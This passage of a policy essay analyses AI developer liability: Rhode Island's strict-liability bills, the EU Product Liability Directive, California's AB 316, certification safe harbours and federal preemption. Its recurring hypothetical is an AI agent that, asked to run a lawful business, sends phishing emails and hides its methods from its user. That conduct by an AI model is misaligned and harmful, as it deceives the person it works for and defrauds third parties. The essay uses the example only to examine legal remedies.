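| A human who did the same would have committed a tort or crime | Met, since this is fraud |
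| Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it | Met, since the user asked for a lawful business and the agent hid its methods |

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but the bill does not let a developer defend itself by saying that AI systems have no mental states. If a human who acted as the agent did would have had the necessary state of mind, the court presumes that the agent had it too, unless the developer proves otherwise.

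The developer can still avoid liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, but a marketer who sent phishing emails would not meet that standard. The victim therefore wins without having to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Legislators do not need to know how common phishing agents will be or how to prevent them, because the rule uses standards that courts already apply to people.

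This approach has drawbacks. The developer is not strictly liable when a user intends the harm, as when a criminal orders an agent to send phishing emails or a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon. A developer also has little reason to make an AI driver safer than a careful human, even if it could do so cheaply. And some dangerous conduct has no human equivalent. If a million trading agents each acted lawfully but together crashed a market, no single agent would have done anything a court would call wrongful in a person.

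The condition about what users could have anticipated would also weaken strict liability as the danger became better known. As stories about misbehaving agents spread, a developer could argue that any user should have anticipated some phishing. If a court agreed, the developer would escape strict liability. A user who had supervised the agent carefully would escape liability too, and the victim would again have to find a precaution the developer should have taken.

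The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a new version of the bill, makes the developer liable unless the user or an intermediary intended the harm or caused it through negligence. The developer no longer escapes liability when a careful user knew that agents sometimes misbehave. The new version also removes the computing threshold and allows users, as well as non-users, to sue.

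In another respect, the 2026 version is more generous to developers. If a model meets the human standard of care, its developer has an absolute defence against both ordinary negligence claims and the new strict liability. Suppose an AI system gives a patient a mistaken diagnosis that a competent doctor might also have given, and the developer had skipped a cheap test that would have caught the error. Today the patient could try to prove negligence, but under this version she would lose. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the new version no longer defines.

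Neither version has become law. In March 2025, a committee recommended holding SB 358 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) shows the same recommendation for the new version a year later.

### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive still requires a defect but makes it easier to prove. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A developer is liable if its software is less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if it was not careless. Courts must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the injury. This rule resembles what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.

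The directive also helps a victim who faces excessive difficulty proving her case because it is too technical. She only has to show that the product was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused her injury, depending on which she cannot prove. The court then presumes the defect or the causal link, and the developer has to disprove it. The woman who received the wrong drug after an agent used her identity could argue that an agent that steals identities has obviously malfunctioned. The developer might still rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects.

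Presumptions like these make the developer bear the loss when no one can show what went wrong. Lawmakers can adopt them without estimating the risk, but a court must still decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a kind of system that may be only a few months old.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss, so most of the phishing victims would have to rely on national law.

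A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. The court would have presumed the causal link if a victim proved that a developer had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did. In the example of the untested monitor, this presumption might have helped a victim who could show only a 40 percent chance that the monitor would have saved her, but she would still have had to prove that the developer had a duty to install it. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

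### Which defences remain

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming the AI alone. They can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The developer of the phishing agent could therefore not argue that the agent alone was to blame. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the phishing, and it would use much of the same evidence to show that the agent devised the plan itself and that no engineer had programmed it. A judge would have to let the jury hear that evidence on whether the phishing was foreseeable, but not on whether the agent alone was to blame. AB 316 therefore does more to exclude a bad argument than to change who wins.

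Companies were already unlikely to win with that argument. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline responsible. California's legislators could settle the point without knowing the size of the risk, because it concerns only who is responsible for the harm.

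Developers can also protect themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term does not bind a stranger who receives a phishing email, but it can pass the cost to a customer that had no control over how the developer trained the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability. It would also let victims collect from the deployer when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, and the deployer could then seek repayment from the developer.

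### What earns protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour shields developers that meet stated conditions from some or all liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would protect developers if they disclosed how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals remained liable for their own use of AI. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that reckless developers would not qualify. A disclosure condition can be easy to write because Congress does not have to know which precautions work. But a developer could accurately describe a dangerous system without making it any safer.

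As Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in early 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state choose private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers could have used certification as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The law California adopted in 2026 is less demanding and sets up a framework for outside assessments.

Dean Ball has proposed a similar exchange for frontier developers. They could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and certified developers would be protected from suits over customers' misuse of their models. People harmed by a criminal who used a chatbot could then not sue its developer, but the phishing agent's victims might still be able to, because the agent's user did not misuse it.

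Under either plan, legislators can leave it to the certifier to determine which precautions work. The certifier has to know this with enough confidence to justify taking away a victim's claim. If it is wrong, the law protects developers for following an unproven standard.

Certification can also stop that standard from rising. Suppose a certified developer's agent is expected to cause $10 million of harm. A new safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $6 million of the harm, but the certifier does not yet require it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard, but one with complete protection from liability saves nothing by buying it and so waits until the certifier requires it. If certification only created a presumption in the developer's favour, which victims could overcome one time in five, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability by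 $1.2 million, which is more than it costs.

Fathom supports independent verification. In remarks about the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He favours competing verifiers that are held accountable for real-world results. Competition could push verifiers to update their standards faster, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. Ball responds that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's authority, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection.

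Both answers depend on someone noticing that a certifier is careless. Its record would soon show this for common harms such as fraud, but might not for rare disasters. A careless certifier could easily approve ten dangerous models without a disaster, and would then look as good as a much stricter competitor.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that breaks an applicable safety regulation counts as defective, at least for the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Compliance counts as evidence in the developer's favour, but a court can still find the product defective. This suits a field with few proven precautions, because a regulator can set minimum requirements without being sure that they are enough.

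### Who decides

Lawmakers also have to decide whether Congress, the states or the courts will have final authority. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. CNA reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Congress has not passed such a law.

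Senators could agree on this duty without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because officials and judges would make the hard judgments. Anyone who wanted to block a model would have to make those judgments before any harm had happened, which is the main difficulty with prior approval. Aides described government enforcement but did not mention lawsuits by victims. Without such lawsuits, this "duty of care" would have little in common with the duty of care in tort law.

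The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Lawyers call this preemption. Federal law can either bar states from setting stricter rules (a ceiling) or allow them to do so (a floor).

A federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, makes sense only if Congress is confident in its own standard. Suppose Congress requires outside audits, and the audits turn out to miss the main danger. A floor would let California require something better and other states learn from the result, while a ceiling would make everyone wait for Congress. Deep uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for a floor, although developers prefer a ceiling because it spares them from following several sets of rules.

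The argument has already changed one bill. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. In November Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

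A bill that preempts state law can block lawsuits even if it doesn't mention them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law barring states from adding requirements for certain medical devices also barred injured patients' tort claims, because a jury's verdict can impose a requirement as a statute can. A developer could make the same argument against a verdict based on inadequate audits. A clause that clearly preserves tort claims would prevent that argument from succeeding. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, which could be coordinated with insurance and testing requirements, but he opposes blocking state liability before Congress has replaced it.

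The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would set minimum federal protections and let states adopt stronger ones. It would also create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In early December the publication Transformer reported that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover the phishing agent. Congress could pass this clause without knowing which safeguards work if victims did not have to prove carelessness. Otherwise, courts would again have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.
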